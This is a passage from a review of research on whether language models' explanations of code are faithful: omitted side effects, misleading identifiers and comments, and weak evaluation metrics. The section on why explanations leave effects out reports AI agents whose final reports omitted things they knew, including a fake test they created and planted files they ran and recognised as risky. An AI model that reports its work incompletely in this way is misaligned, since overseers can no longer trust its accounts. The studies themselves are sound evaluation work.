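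Counting mentions can also make an explanation look more complete than it is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, wrote questions about what had happened during 37 coding tasks and had a model answer them. The model got 92.7% right from the full record and 52.0% from the agents' reports alone. Two people examined a sample of the facts that a reader could not recover from the reports. By their weighted estimates, in more than half the cases the report mentioned the fact but in too little detail. One report referred to a fake "psql" test (psql is a database program) but didn't identify the two scripts the agent had created or explain what each did. When Xu and colleagues added bare mentions of such facts to the reports, the answers did not detectably improve. Similarly, "stashes your changes first" would mention the first part of the Git command but omit that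 the changes won't be restored.

Some researchers give a model the explanation without the code, ask it to recreate the code, and test the result, which avoids having to list what the explanation should mention. *Remember Your Trace* applies this method to 312 functions with 564 test cases, and *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026) uses the differences between the original and recreated code to fill gaps in the documentation. The method favors complete explanations, but it can miss omitted side effects in two ways. The model may use the function's name to guess a step that the explanation left out, and tests that check only the returned value will pass even if the new function omits a deletion that the original performed. Khatib and colleagues decided against the method because chance differences in the recreated code could hide whether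 an explanation had captured a small change.

The easiest way to check a summary for omissions is to ask a model to rate it. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), the judge gives a score from 1 to 5 for how much of the information in the code a summary covers. A reader can't tell from a 4 whether the summary left out a deletion or a variable's type. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) has a better version for COBOL, an old business language. Its prompt lists file operations among the things a summary must cover and asks the judge to identify the omitted parts of the code.

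### Results from completeness studies

No published study seems to have measured how often language models' explanations of code omit a deletion, a network request or a changed setting. The closest studies measure either completeness in general or side effects in descriptions whose authorship is unknown.

*Formal Methods Meets Readability* (2025) reports a test in which Grok-3, a model from early 2025, documented Java code that came with formal specifications, which are precise statements of what each method requires and guarantees. A language model then scored the documentation's completeness against the specifications. Documentation written from the code alone scored 87% for methods and 85% for classes, and both scores were 92% when the code in the prompt included the specifications. These scores are fairly high, but a model did the grading, and code with formal specifications tends to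 be small and self-contained, with few files or network connections to affect.

Omissions were the most common fault in *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025), where models explained how passages of documentation related to code in two open-source projects. More than 97% of the explanations were at least partly correct, but far fewer were fully correct. The best model on this measure, OpenAI's o3-mini from early 2025, gave fully correct explanations 54.8% of the time on one project and 71.1% on the other. Of the explanations that were not fully correct, 39.3% on average lacked key details and another 30.0% were incomplete in other ways. A typical incomplete explanation might correctly state that a function retrieves results but omit that they arrive a page at a time.

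Shi and colleagues provide the largest count specific to side effects. Their checker, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), examined 17,030 tools and found 1,907 whose description did not match the code. Undeclared side effects were the main problem in about 470 of these (24.8%), or just under 3% of all the tools examined. The true figure is probably higher because the checker counted each tool only under its main problem. They did not separate descriptions written by people from those written by models, so the 3% isn't an error rate for either.

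Undocumented effects cause trouble in practice. *Undocumented and unchecked*, an earlier study of 4,900 distinct Android crashes, links 19% of them to exceptions missing from the documentation. But adding the missing information may not be enough. In a randomized trial by Kechagia and colleagues, better documentation of exceptions did not make apps more stable. Making the exceptions "checked", so that Java forces programmers to handle them, worked better.

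### Why explanations leave effects out

One possible cause is that early systems trained on single-sentence descriptions, which have room for a function's purpose and little else. Short training descriptions can't be the main reason now, since *Context Matters* (2026) found that generated descriptions were about six times as long as the human-written ones. Models may still have learned from programmers which facts to leave out, though nobody appears to have tested this. The Commons IO results do show that programmers leave out many.

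Requests for brevity probably contribute to these omissions. In an example from *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), the instructions asked for a summary without extensive detail, and human raters gave a step-by-step summary only 2.75 out of 5. The researchers' idea of a good summary was "The method iterates over a directory stream and filters out non-directory files." If developers train models to please such raters, the models will learn to leave things out. But Khatib and colleagues asked for a plain English explanation with no length limit, and GPT-4 (the November 2023 version) still left out details that affected what the code did. Xu and colleagues also found that agents' reports could convey more at the same total length. Rewriting them with the full record available raised the share of correct answers by about eight points.

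There is stronger evidence that explanations omit effects because they happen in code the model was not shown. *Revisiting Exception Handling Practices with Exception Flow Analysis* (2017) found that the documentation of outside libraries covered 93% of the possible exceptions in the Java projects it examined and 71% in the C# projects. Someone reading only the function would not have seen that information. Commands can also hide their effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes 11 tasks in which a routine command had hidden destructive effects, some of them behind a Makefile (a file of build instructions) or a compiled program. None of the agents reliably prevented the damage under ordinary conditions. OpenAI's coding agent Codex did ask for permission, but its request showed only the command, not what it would do. `npm test` carries the same risk, because it runs whatever the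 project's settings define as the tests. Hidden code can't be the reason an explanation omits `git stash drop`, though, because that command is visible.

The remaining possibility is that a model describes the code's main purpose and omits the rest. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) reports that descriptions of what code is meant to achieve typically failed to expose bugs involving side effects, because such effects are hard to express as something the user wants. Khatib and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The changes that GPT-4's explanations failed to reveal were in longer programs (a median of 116 lines, against 60 for those they revealed), while a change's position in the program made no detectable difference. But longer programs are also harder to understand, so the difference in length is not conclusive evidence.

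Better evidence comes from cases where a model demonstrably had the information. The agents in Xu and colleagues' study answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when asked directly, but their reports supported only 52.0%. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents unintentionally ran a planted file in 62 trials and expressed awareness of the risk in 46 of them, but mentioned the problem in only 13 final reports. These reports covered long tasks, which leave more to omit than a description of one command does. They still suggest that many omissions arise when a model selects what to report, rather than from a failure to detect the problem.

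Models can also find side effects in code when asked to. Shi and colleagues' checker, which had the code of the called functions and a list of effect types, caught 119 of 120 undeclared side effects the researchers had planted. The wording of the question made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 47% of 197 real mismatches of all kinds when asked whether the description was consistent with the code, and all of them when asked whether it was inconsistent, though about one in five of its warnings was false with the second wording.

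Predicting exceptions is a narrower test, because the model gets a program with its input and has to name the exception, if any. The best model in *ThrowBench* (2025), Qwen2.5 Coder, scored 38% on F1, which combines precision and recall. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), which used different programs, GPT-5 Nano, a small model from 2025, scored at least 88% on those that raised exceptions. The two tests are too different to show how much models improved, but the second suggests that inability is no longer the main reason models leave out side effects when explaining short programs. A user would therefore probably learn more by asking what a command deletes, overwrites, sends or changes than by asking what it does.

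## Experiments with misleading names and comments

Maharaj and colleagues' annotators had to judge whether a name or something else had caused each error. Experiments can test the effect of names directly. Researchers edit a function without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming its identifiers or adding a comment, and compare a model's answers about the two versions. A description that was faithful to the first version is also faithful to the second, so if the model's answers get worse across hundreds of functions, the names or comments are the cause.

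This test changes a program's names but not what it does, so a good explanation has to stay the same. Khatib and colleagues ran the reverse test, in which a good explanation had to change because they altered what the program did and kept its names.

### Four sets of names for one function

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed recent experiment of this kind, which they call Face/Off. One of their examples is a function that measures how far a list of numbers lies from its average:

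```python
def mean_absolute_deviation(numbers):
    mean = sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
    return sum(abs(x - mean) for x in numbers) / len(numbers)
```

For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 the average is 2.5 and the function returns 1.0. Face/Off presents each function under four naming conditions:

- Original: the programmer's own names.
- Similar: names close in meaning, such as `values` instead of `numbers`.
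- Anonymous: placeholders such as `func0`, `para0` and `var0`.
- Confusing: names from an unrelated "donor" function, picked at random. The donor for this example counts even and odd numbers.

With the donor's names, the code looks like this:

```python
def even_odd_count(num):
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
    return sum(abs(x - even_count) for x in num) / len(num)
```

The renamed code still returns 1.0 for the same list. Shen and colleagues checked that only the names had changed in the code's syntax tree. They also did not rename functions defined outside the snippet, because doing so could make the program run different code.

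The experiments mainly used 600 functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of open-source functions with programmers' descriptions. They tested four general models from 2024: GPT-3.5-turbo (the January version), GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

### Choosing between two descriptions

In the most informative test, the model saw a function and two descriptions, and had to pick the one that fitted. One was the function's own description and the other was the donor's. These are the shares of correct choices:

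| Model | Original names | Anonymous names | Confusing names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

GPT-4o-mini's scores show that misleading names can lead a model to a wrong answer, not just deprive it of useful clues. With anonymous names, it still chose the correct description 98.98% of the time, so the rest of the code was enough to identify it. The confusing version contains exactly the same instructions, so GPT-4o-mini should have scored about 99% there too if the only problem were missing clues. But it was wrong for nearly one function in four, and every wrong choice was the description that matched the false names.

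Removing the names lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy by about 11 points, and replacing them with false ones lowered it by another 29, to 52.39%. That is close to chance, but the model wasn't simply guessing, since it could pick the right description for four functions in five without the names.

Models might do badly with donor names simply because the names make the code strange, rather than because they suggest the donor function. Names from a third function, unrelated to either description, would have tested this directly, but Shen and colleagues did not include them in this test. Their analysis of written summaries partly addresses the question. They compared summaries of the confusingly named functions with the right description, the donor's description and one chosen at random. The summaries were closest to the right description, but they were closer to the donor's than to the random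 one, so the false names did move them towards the donor's description.

The models' summaries also scored lower overall. GPT-4o-mini's average score on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording follows the same order as a reference description, fell from 17.81 with the original names to 14.44 with anonymous names and 13.73 with confusing ones. Most of that drop came from removing the names rather than replacing them with false ones. But a model that isn't given the word "deviation" may well describe the calculation correctly in other words and score lower for it, so the choice between two descriptions is better evidence about faithfulness.

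The task in a third test was to judge whether a single description matched the code. GPT-4o-mini accepted 76.5% of the correct descriptions with the original names, 59.5% with anonymous names and 39.2% with confusing ones. It seldom accepted a wrong description under any condition, so its main mistake was rejecting correct ones. A model used to check explanations of badly named code is therefore likely to flag some correct explanations as wrong.

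The averaging function also shows the effect in code completion. Shen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the function's first lines and asked it to write the rest. It completed the function correctly with the original names and with placeholders. When the names were `even_odd_count` and `even_count`, it wrote code that returned the difference between the counts of even and odd numbers, which is 0 for 1, 2, 3, 4. The line above this code, which computes an average, served no purpose. This is one selected example, but false names also lowered the share of working completions for all four models, by 17% to 34% of the original score.

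### Which names matter

Function names seem to matter most. Shen and colleagues replaced one identifier at a time and scored the resulting summaries. The average ROUGE-L score was lowest, at 16.78, when they replaced a function's name, compared with 18.49 for a parameter (an input to the function) and 19.03 for a variable. A function's name appeared only 1.1 times per snippet on average, against 3.3 times for a parameter, so its influence doesn't come from repetition. Function names appear at the top of the function and usually summarize all of it, but the experiment doesn't show which of these features explains their influence.

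GPT-4o-mini also relied on names defined outside the snippet. In a separate experiment, Shen and colleagues kept each of these names in one line at the top of the code and replaced it with a placeholder everywhere else. The model's accuracy on the single-description test was 75.51%, compared with 79.34% for code that had a similar extra block but kept the outside names in place. Some of this reliance is unavoidable because the snippets didn't include the names' definitions.

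Misleading names had little effect when models were asked to identify a variable's type. Shen and colleagues selected 317 variables whose type (number, text, list and so on) was clear from the surrounding code, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to name it. Replacing the original names with anonymous or misleading ones changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini did slightly better with misleading names (84.9%) than with the originals (82.6%).

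Shen and colleagues conclude that names matter less when nearby code is enough to determine the answer. That is plausible, but their control, the type test, was also easier. It changed only one variable's name and kept the function's name, while the main experiment changed all the local names together. Many of the types were also easy enough that the models scored close to the maximum. GPT-4o-mini scored 98.98% when choosing between two descriptions of anonymous code, so the code was nearly always enough to determine the answer there too, yet false names greatly reduced accuracy on that task. The type test may therefore be better evidence about simple, local questions than about explanations, which have to cover a whole function.

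### Warnings and retraining

If models treat names as accurate unless told otherwise, a warning should help. Shen and colleagues tried two kinds of warning. One added examples of misleadingly named code with correct answers. The other told the model that names might have been changed and asked it to replace them all with placeholders before answering. Several scores on misleadingly named code rose, and scores on ordinary code hardly changed, but no model did as well on the misleadingly named code as on the original.

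GPT-3.5-turbo's best result stayed below its score on anonymous code, even though one of the instructions was to anonymize the code first. An ordinary program can do that renaming reliably before the code reaches the model. This would presumably have restored GPT-4o-mini's 99% on the choice between two descriptions. It would also remove every helpful name, so Shen and colleagues don't recommend it as a general safeguard.

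Training on anonymized code involved a similar trade-off. CodeT5, a small model from 2021, scored 22.64 on ROUGE-L with original names and 11.69 with confusing ones. After training on anonymized functions, it scored 20.85 and 14.95. The gap roughly halved, partly because the model got worse at describing code with original names. Training on an equal mix of original and anonymized functions kept the score for original names at 22.68 but raised the score for confusing names only to 12.34.

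### Earlier work on hiding and swapping names

Function names already mattered in older systems. Al-Kaswan, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Source Code Pre-Trained Language Models to Summarise Decompiled Binaries*, trained CodeT5 to describe functions in decompiled code, which a tool reconstructs from a compiled program when the original source is missing. They scored the descriptions with BLEU, which measures wording overlap with reference descriptions. The score was 58.82 with the available names, 46.99 without the function's name and 44.21 with no names at all, so removing the function's name alone caused about four-fifths of the total drop. Many near-identical functions appeared in both the training and test data, which inflated all these scores. After duplicates were removed, the scores were 42.48 with names and 25.38 without them, a wider gap than before.

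That study removed names but did not add false ones. In *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization*, Haldar and Hockenmaier tested both changes on function names. They hid the name by moving each letter one place along the alphabet, so that `get_vid_from_url` became `hfu_wje_gspn_vsm`, and tried to mislead the model by using another function's name, such as `train`. Google's PaLM 2 (2023) scored 19.23 on BLEU with the true name, 18.72 with the scrambled one and 15.69 with the false one, so the false name lowered its score much more than the scrambled one. Llama 2 70B (2023) scored 22.41, 21.25 and 21.23, so the false name lowered its average about as much as the scrambled one.

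Haldar and Hockenmaier also deleted the whole function body and gave Llama 2 70B only the line with the function's name and inputs. The model still scored 18.16, or 81% of its score for the complete function. It could write something close to the programmer's description without seeing any of the code in the body.

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested larger and newer models. The models summarized Python classes (groups of related functions) before and after the meaningful names were removed, and GPT-4o scored the summaries out of 100 against reference descriptions. Scores fell from 87.3 to 58.7 for GPT-4o's own summaries, from 86.2 to 66.4 for Llama 4 Maverick's, from 87.2 to 72.1 for Qwen3-Coder 480B's and from 87.7 to 76.7 for DeepSeek V3's. GPT-4o recognized one class as the game Minesweeper when the code included names such as `MinesweeperGame` and `check_won`.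 Without those names, it described line by line how the code updated a grid.

That second summary is less useful to most readers but not necessarily less faithful. The word "Minesweeper" was in the names, and a summary without it may still describe every step correctly. A step-by-step account could even be safer than a confident statement of purpose for someone who wants to know whether a program deletes files. The large drops on classes therefore mainly measure how much the names reveal about a program's purpose. The same models' scores changed by between −5.6 and +0.7 points on solutions to competition problems, where variables typically have names like `a` and `n` and the method itself reveals the purpose.

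### False comments and print statements

Besides names, code contains ordinary language in comments and print statements. Comments are notes to human readers, which the computer skips. Print statements display text on the screen while a program runs. Either can be wrong, for instance because somebody changed the code and forgot to update the text.

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how false text of this kind affects models' understanding of code. Seventeen models had to predict what short programs would return for given inputs. Of the 1,279 questions, 800 used small functions written by a language model, all named `f`. The other 479 used people's solutions to problems on the practice site LeetCode, and these functions had meaningful names.

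GPT-4o wrote the false messages, and the researchers kept only those that contradicted the code. They placed them beside loops, conditions, return statements and other parts of the program, either as comments or as print statements. The print statements added text to the screen but did not alter the returned value. These were the average drops in accuracy when the models had to answer without working through the program first:

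| Change to the code | Average drop, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Placeholders instead of names | 4.6 |
| False comments | 13.5 |
| False print statements | 13.3 |
| A false hint about the result | 11.1 |

False comments lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 points on the model-written functions and 19 points on the LeetCode solutions. Adding more false comments lowered accuracy further, at least in the Qwen models Lam and colleagues used for that test. The drop for placeholders, 4.6 points overall, was 2.4 points on the model-written functions, which were already called `f`, and 8.2 points on the LeetCode solutions. This difference fits the finding that function names matter most.

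The false hint was a single comment with a plausible but wrong statement about what the program would do. It had less effect than scattered false comments on most models, but more on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024). On the LeetCode solutions, that model's score fell by 7 points with the scattered comments and by 32 points, to about 42%, with the hint.

Telling the models to ignore comments barely helped when they had to answer immediately. On the LeetCode solutions, GPT-4o scored 64.5% on clean code, 45.7% with false comments, and 45.9% with false comments plus an instruction to ignore them.

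### Effects of reasoning

All those results come from immediate answers. Lam and colleagues also asked the 17 models to work through each program step by step. Accuracy rose, and the false text did less damage. Relative to clean code, false comments now lowered accuracy by an average of 15%, down from 24%, and false hints lowered it by 6%, down from 20%. GPT-4o did particularly well, answering 91.8% of the questions about clean code correctly, up from 68.8%, and losing only 5% of that accuracy to false comments.

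Print statements remained more harmful, with a loss of 20% instead of 24%. A model that traces a program must treat each print statement as an instruction, so the false message enters its working, and later steps may depend on it.

The instruction to ignore comments helped more when models also worked step by step. DeepSeek-V3 improved from 70.2% to 82.1% on the commented LeetCode solutions. It had scored 92.1% on the clean ones, so the instruction recovered about half the loss.

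Lam and colleagues then tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, three models from early 2025 trained to reason at length before answering. All scored above 93% on clean code. False print statements lowered their scores by less than 4 points and false comments by less than 6, except that o3-mini lost 12 points on the LeetCode solutions when set to reason briefly.

A false hint affected the models differently. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B lost about a point on the LeetCode solutions. o3-mini lost 20 points when set to reason briefly and 28 when set to reason at length, so extra reasoning made it more vulnerable to the hint. QwQ-32B scored well but wrote more than twice as much as it did for clean code, and in four of the 479 cases its output ran past 32,000 tokens. In those four, it worked out the correct answer, then returned to the hint, questioned that answer, and eventually filled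 its output with the word "Hmm".

Reasoning therefore lets a model check the text against the instructions, and most models did this well, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the instructions when the two conflict.

### From predicting output to explaining code

Output prediction is convenient because a computer can check whether the predicted value is right, and nobody has to judge the wording. But it is only indirect evidence about explanations, for several reasons.

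Predicting a function's output concerns one input, while explaining the function means covering all inputs and deciding what to mention. A model could trace a particular list correctly but still summarize the function from its name, or fully understand the function but make an arithmetic error. An explanation can also point out a conflict, such as a comment that describes the returned list as sorted when the code returns it unsorted. That would be more useful than describing the comment or the code alone, but a score for output predictions doesn't measure it.

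The effect also depends heavily on the question. When Lam and colleagues gave models the output and asked for an input that would produce it, false comments did not hurt performance on average. Many inputs can give the same output, and the false comments sometimes led models to a simple input that happened to produce the right one.

Models may also have seen public test questions and their answers during training. Le, Pham and colleagues checked for this by changing the inputs so that the old answers were no longer correct. On the competition problems, GPT-4o gave the old answer in 13 cases when the code had its original names, in five when the names were strings of lookalike characters, and in two when they were misleading. Familiar names apparently helped it recall a stored answer. When accuracy drops after renaming, part of the drop may come from losing that shortcut, and that part is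 weak evidence of whether the model would believe a false name in code it had never seen.

Unreadable names also cause errors. When names were made of lookalike characters, such as long runs of 1s and l's, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on questions about the more complicated classes fell from 90.0% to 69.3%, presumably because it mixed up the variables. Misleading names lowered its accuracy on these questions only to 88.8%.

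### Results from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Face/Off's test, a choice between two descriptions, on a model released in 2026. The studies of newer models used other tasks, and their results conflict.

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr replaced the names in short Python functions with common but irrelevant ones from popular projects, then asked models to predict the output. Accuracy fell from 99.24% to 98.37% for Gemini 3 Pro (late 2025) and from 99.24% to about 76% for GPT-5.2 (December 2025).

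Other results in the same study suggest that GPT-5.2's drop is not strong evidence that a recent model relies on names. Its score also fell to about 76% when the researchers kept the names and rearranged the code without changing its behaviour, and to about 80% when they changed only the input. A model that merely followed names would have had no trouble with a new input. GPT-5.2 evidently did much better on the exact published questions than on close variants, and changing the names was only one of several changes that lowered its score. The smaller GPT-5 Nano, from August 2025, scored about 97% on both old and new inputs.

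In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 programs in which some names contradicted the calculation. In readable code, the model overrode the wrong names in every test. In deliberately disguised code, it kept them when it rewrote the program, but in 15 of 17 such runs its comments or prose described the operation correctly. The case study covers two programs, and one person designed it and scored the results knowing which names were false, so it gives no general error rate.

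When Khatib and colleagues altered programs but kept names that fitted the old behaviour, GPT-5.2's explanations revealed far more of the changes than GPT-4's did. Together, these results suggest that the best current models follow a false name in a short, readable function much less often than GPT-4o-mini did in Face/Off. They probably still do it sometimes, but the rate is unknown.

### Whether relying on names is reasonable

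Names are usually accurate, which is an obvious objection to all these experiments. Programmers choose them to tell readers what code does, and a model that ignored them would lose useful evidence. Shen and colleagues accept this, but they criticize how much weight models give to names when the code contradicts them.

How much weight is right depends on how well the reader understands the code. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 99% of function names are accurate and that a model misreads the body of one function in ten. The name and the model's reading of the body can then disagree in two ways:

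name right, body misread: 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099

name wrong, body read correctly: 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009

A misread body is 11 times as likely as a false name, so this model should trust the name. Now suppose a better model misreads only one body in a thousand. The probability that the name is right and the model misread the body becomes 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.001, and the probability that the name is false and the model read the body correctly becomes 0.01 × 0.999 ≈ 0.010. When the two conflict, this model's reading of the body is right about ten times out of eleven. Trusting the name over the body therefore makes sense only for models that read code poorly. GPT-4o-mini chose the right description for 99% of the anonymous functions, so on that task it read code well enough to do much better than the 76% it scored when the names were false.

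The calculation also assumes that every mistake matters equally and that wrong names arise by accident. Both assumptions fail for someone deciding whether to run unfamiliar code. Their main concern is a destructive function with a harmless-looking name, and an attacker can choose that name on purpose.

Names are also more useful for some questions than others. They are often the only evidence of what a function is for, or of what an unseen function does, but they don't help determine whether a visible line deletes a file. Models can often recognize what code does even without meaningful names. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) reports that models still recognized most implementations of standard algorithms after the researchers replaced all the names with random ones. Removing the original names may even have prevented some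 errors, such as assuming that any method called "sort" is a bubble sort, which is one way of sorting.

A second reply is that people rely on names too. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research in which descriptive names helped programmers find faults faster and misleading cues gave them false first impressions. If human readers make the same mistake, it seems unfair to treat it as a defect specific to language models.

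Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, allow a direct comparison. They took an earlier experiment in which 50 computer science students predicted the output of short functions, and gave the same functions to small open models:

| | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
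| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |

The two models, both from 2025, were about as accurate with meaningless names as with the originals, but lost 11 or 12 points when the names were misleading. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern on a different task in Face/Off. The students as a group lost only 2.5 points.

The average doesn't show how results differed by experience. Beginners' scores fell from 34.2% to 26.3% with misleading names, while the most experienced group's rose from 40.5% to 55.6%. That rise may be due to chance, since the 50 students were split into three groups. The students had to trace each function to get an answer, and they took longer when the names were uninformative. Someone skimming a function to see roughly what it does might trust the name much more. So people do rely on names, but these results don't support the claim that they are misled as easily as the models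 were.

The names in these experiments are also more extreme than most in real software. Few programmers would call a measure of deviation `even_odd_count`, and Shen and colleagues present their confusing names as a stress test, not an estimate of how often models go wrong in practice. Real names tend to be partly right. For example, `get_backup_status` does return a number related to backups. A partly right name gives a reader less reason to be suspicious, so it could be more misleading than an absurd one, though nobody seems to have compared the two. The invented database lookup for `getJobID` shows that a model can go wrong with a name that no experimenter chose.

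Most of the functions were also short and came without the rest of their project's code. A model with access to the whole project could look up what an unfamiliar function does instead of guessing from its name. But it would also see many more names and comments, any of which could be wrong. *Context Matters* notes that no existing study directly tests whether more context makes models rely less on function names.

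## Why common quality scores miss false explanations

Many of the experiments on names scored summaries by how closely they matched a reference description, usually the programmer's own comment. A close match doesn't show that an explanation is true, because a false explanation can share nearly all its words with the reference and a true one can share none. Such scores are popular because calculating thousands of them takes very little computation. In *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation*, Robinson and Kummerfeld (2025) looked at ten code summarization papers from 2024 and found that six relied only on such scores.

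### Comparing words

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts have in common in the same order, allowing gaps. Suppose the reference description is "deletes temporary files older than seven days", and two models write:

- False: "deletes temporary files newer than seven days"
- True: "removes stale temp data after a week"

The false sentence shares six words with the reference, in order, and both have seven words. ROUGE-L combines the shared part of the generated text (precision) with the shared part of the reference (recall):

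precision = 6 ÷ 7, recall = 6 ÷ 7

ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 6 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.86

The true sentence shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0. (Precision and recall here count words, not claims as in the earlier definitions.) A user who believed the false sentence would expect to lose this week's files and keep the old ones, when the opposite will happen.

BLEU counts shared runs of one to four words. The false sentence shares 6 of its 7 single words, 4 of its 6 pairs, 2 of its 5 triples and none of its 4 four-word runs. BLEU multiplies these fractions and takes the fourth root, so one zero makes the score zero. Researchers therefore often "smooth" the counts for short texts. One common method adds 1 to the top and bottom of every fraction except the first. With this method, the false sentence scores about 0.50, while the true one still scores 0. Because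 BLEU has several variants, *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021) compares them with human ratings and recommends which to use.

METEOR, a related score, also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches, so it could give the true sentence credit for "removes". But the false sentence would still have only one wrong word in seven.

### Comparing meanings

Embedding similarity is meant to handle paraphrases. A neural network turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts used in similar ways get similar lists. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as arrows in space. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. SentenceBERT makes one embedding for a whole sentence, while BERTScore makes one for each word or part of a word and matches them between the two texts.

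"Removes stale temp data after a week" should score much higher on this measure than on ROUGE-L. But "older" and "newer" appear in very similar sentences, so their embeddings tend to be similar. The false sentence differs from the reference only in that word and will probably still score very high.

*Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (2022) found that embeddings matched people's ratings of similarity better than BLEU did. However, measuring similarity more accurately is useful only if the reference is good.

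References are often poor. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* found many incorrect descriptions in CodeXGLUE, a standard collection of tests for ten software tasks, and had to use new, hand-checked examples instead. CodeXGLUE's code summarization examples are a filtered version of CodeSearchNet, the source of the references in Face/Off. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, experienced programmers rated how fully summaries covered long Java functions. The original developers' summaries averaged 2.97 out of 5, and those by GPT-4-turbo (a model from late 2023) averaged 4.68. A score based on similarity to the developers' summaries would penalize GPT-4-turbo for including details the developers left out.

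### Nine predictors and 141 comments

Kang and colleagues tested whether existing methods could tell accurate comments from inaccurate ones. They tried nine predictors on the 141 GPT-3.5 comments that they could label unambiguously. Some compared the comment with the developer's comment or with the code, and others were detectors designed to find mismatched comments or inaccurate answers. They also asked the model whether the comment and the code were inconsistent.

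They applied two statistical tests to each predictor. Welch's t-test checks whether the average output differs between accurate and inaccurate comments by more than chance would explain. The point-biserial correlation measures how strongly a number, such as a similarity score, is related to a yes-or-no label. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

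| Predictor | Method | p, Welch's t-test | p, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Compares with developer's comment | 0.385 | 0.405 |
| SentenceBERT | Compares with developer's comment | 0.177 | 0.163 |
| CodeT5 | Compares with code | 0.669 | 0.657 |
| CodeBERT | Compares with code | 0.254 | 0.275 |
| DocChecker | Detects mismatched comments | 0.735 | 0.738 |
| Deep-JIT | Detects mismatched comments | 0.207 | 0.246 |
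| GPT-3.5 | Answers directly | 0.249 | 0.227 |
| GPT-3.5 | Reasons before answering | 0.168 | 0.156 |
| CID | Detects inaccurate answers | 0.747 | 0.748 |

None of the nine predictors came close to significance, but 141 comments are too few to rule out a weak relationship with accuracy. A test of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.1 almost four times out of five, but would miss one of 0.3 only about one time in twenty.

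Even a correlation of 0.3 would not be much use to a reader. If a third of the comments were inaccurate, a predictor that good would rank a random accurate comment above a random inaccurate one only about two times in three, compared with one in two for guessing. So the result doesn't rule out a weak relationship, but it is good evidence that none of the nine is a dependable filter for comments like these. Bad labels probably don't explain the result, since a detector that Kang and colleagues built did have a significant relationship with accuracy. The result for direct questions applies to GPT-3.5, though, and a stronger model might do better.

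### A larger set of expert labels

In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 12,500 code comments that five small open models from 2023 and 2024 wrote in English, Dutch, Polish, Greek and Chinese. Native speakers with programming experience labelled each comment correct, partially correct or incorrect.

Correct comments tended to score slightly higher on BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR and the neural scores, but all three groups overlapped so heavily that no cut-off would have separated them. The labelling method should have given these scores an advantage, because a comment counted as correct only if it included everything in the original comment, which was also the reference. For the same reason, the labels measure completeness and language as well as truth.

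Embedding scores were also too generous. The experts judged 64% of the English comments fully correct and only 12% of the Chinese ones, yet the embedding scores for Chinese were only slightly lower. BERTScore uses a different network for Chinese, so its scores may not be strictly comparable across languages. Katzy and colleagues also scored random strings of tokens in place of comments, and the neural scores often failed to distinguish these from real ones. Word-overlap scores were lower overall but reflected the differences between languages. They may be useful for comparing averages over hundreds of comments, but they can't identify which comments are wrong.

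### Summaries of scrambled code

Another way to test a score is to give a model code that no longer makes sense. Shen and colleagues shuffled the tokens (names, symbols and other small parts) of each function and asked GPT-3.5-turbo (the January 2024 version) for a one-sentence summary. On a scale of 0 to 100, its average ROUGE-L score was 18.75 for intact code, 17.80 with half the tokens shuffled, and still 15.04 with all of them shuffled.

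What code does depends on the order of its tokens. For example, a program might delete a file if `age > limit`. Swapping the two names gives `limit > age`, which has the same tokens but deletes the new files instead of the old ones. If all of a function's tokens were shuffled, nobody could tell which of these the original did. A measure of faithfulness should therefore have fallen drastically when the tokens were shuffled, but ROUGE-L kept 80% of its value.

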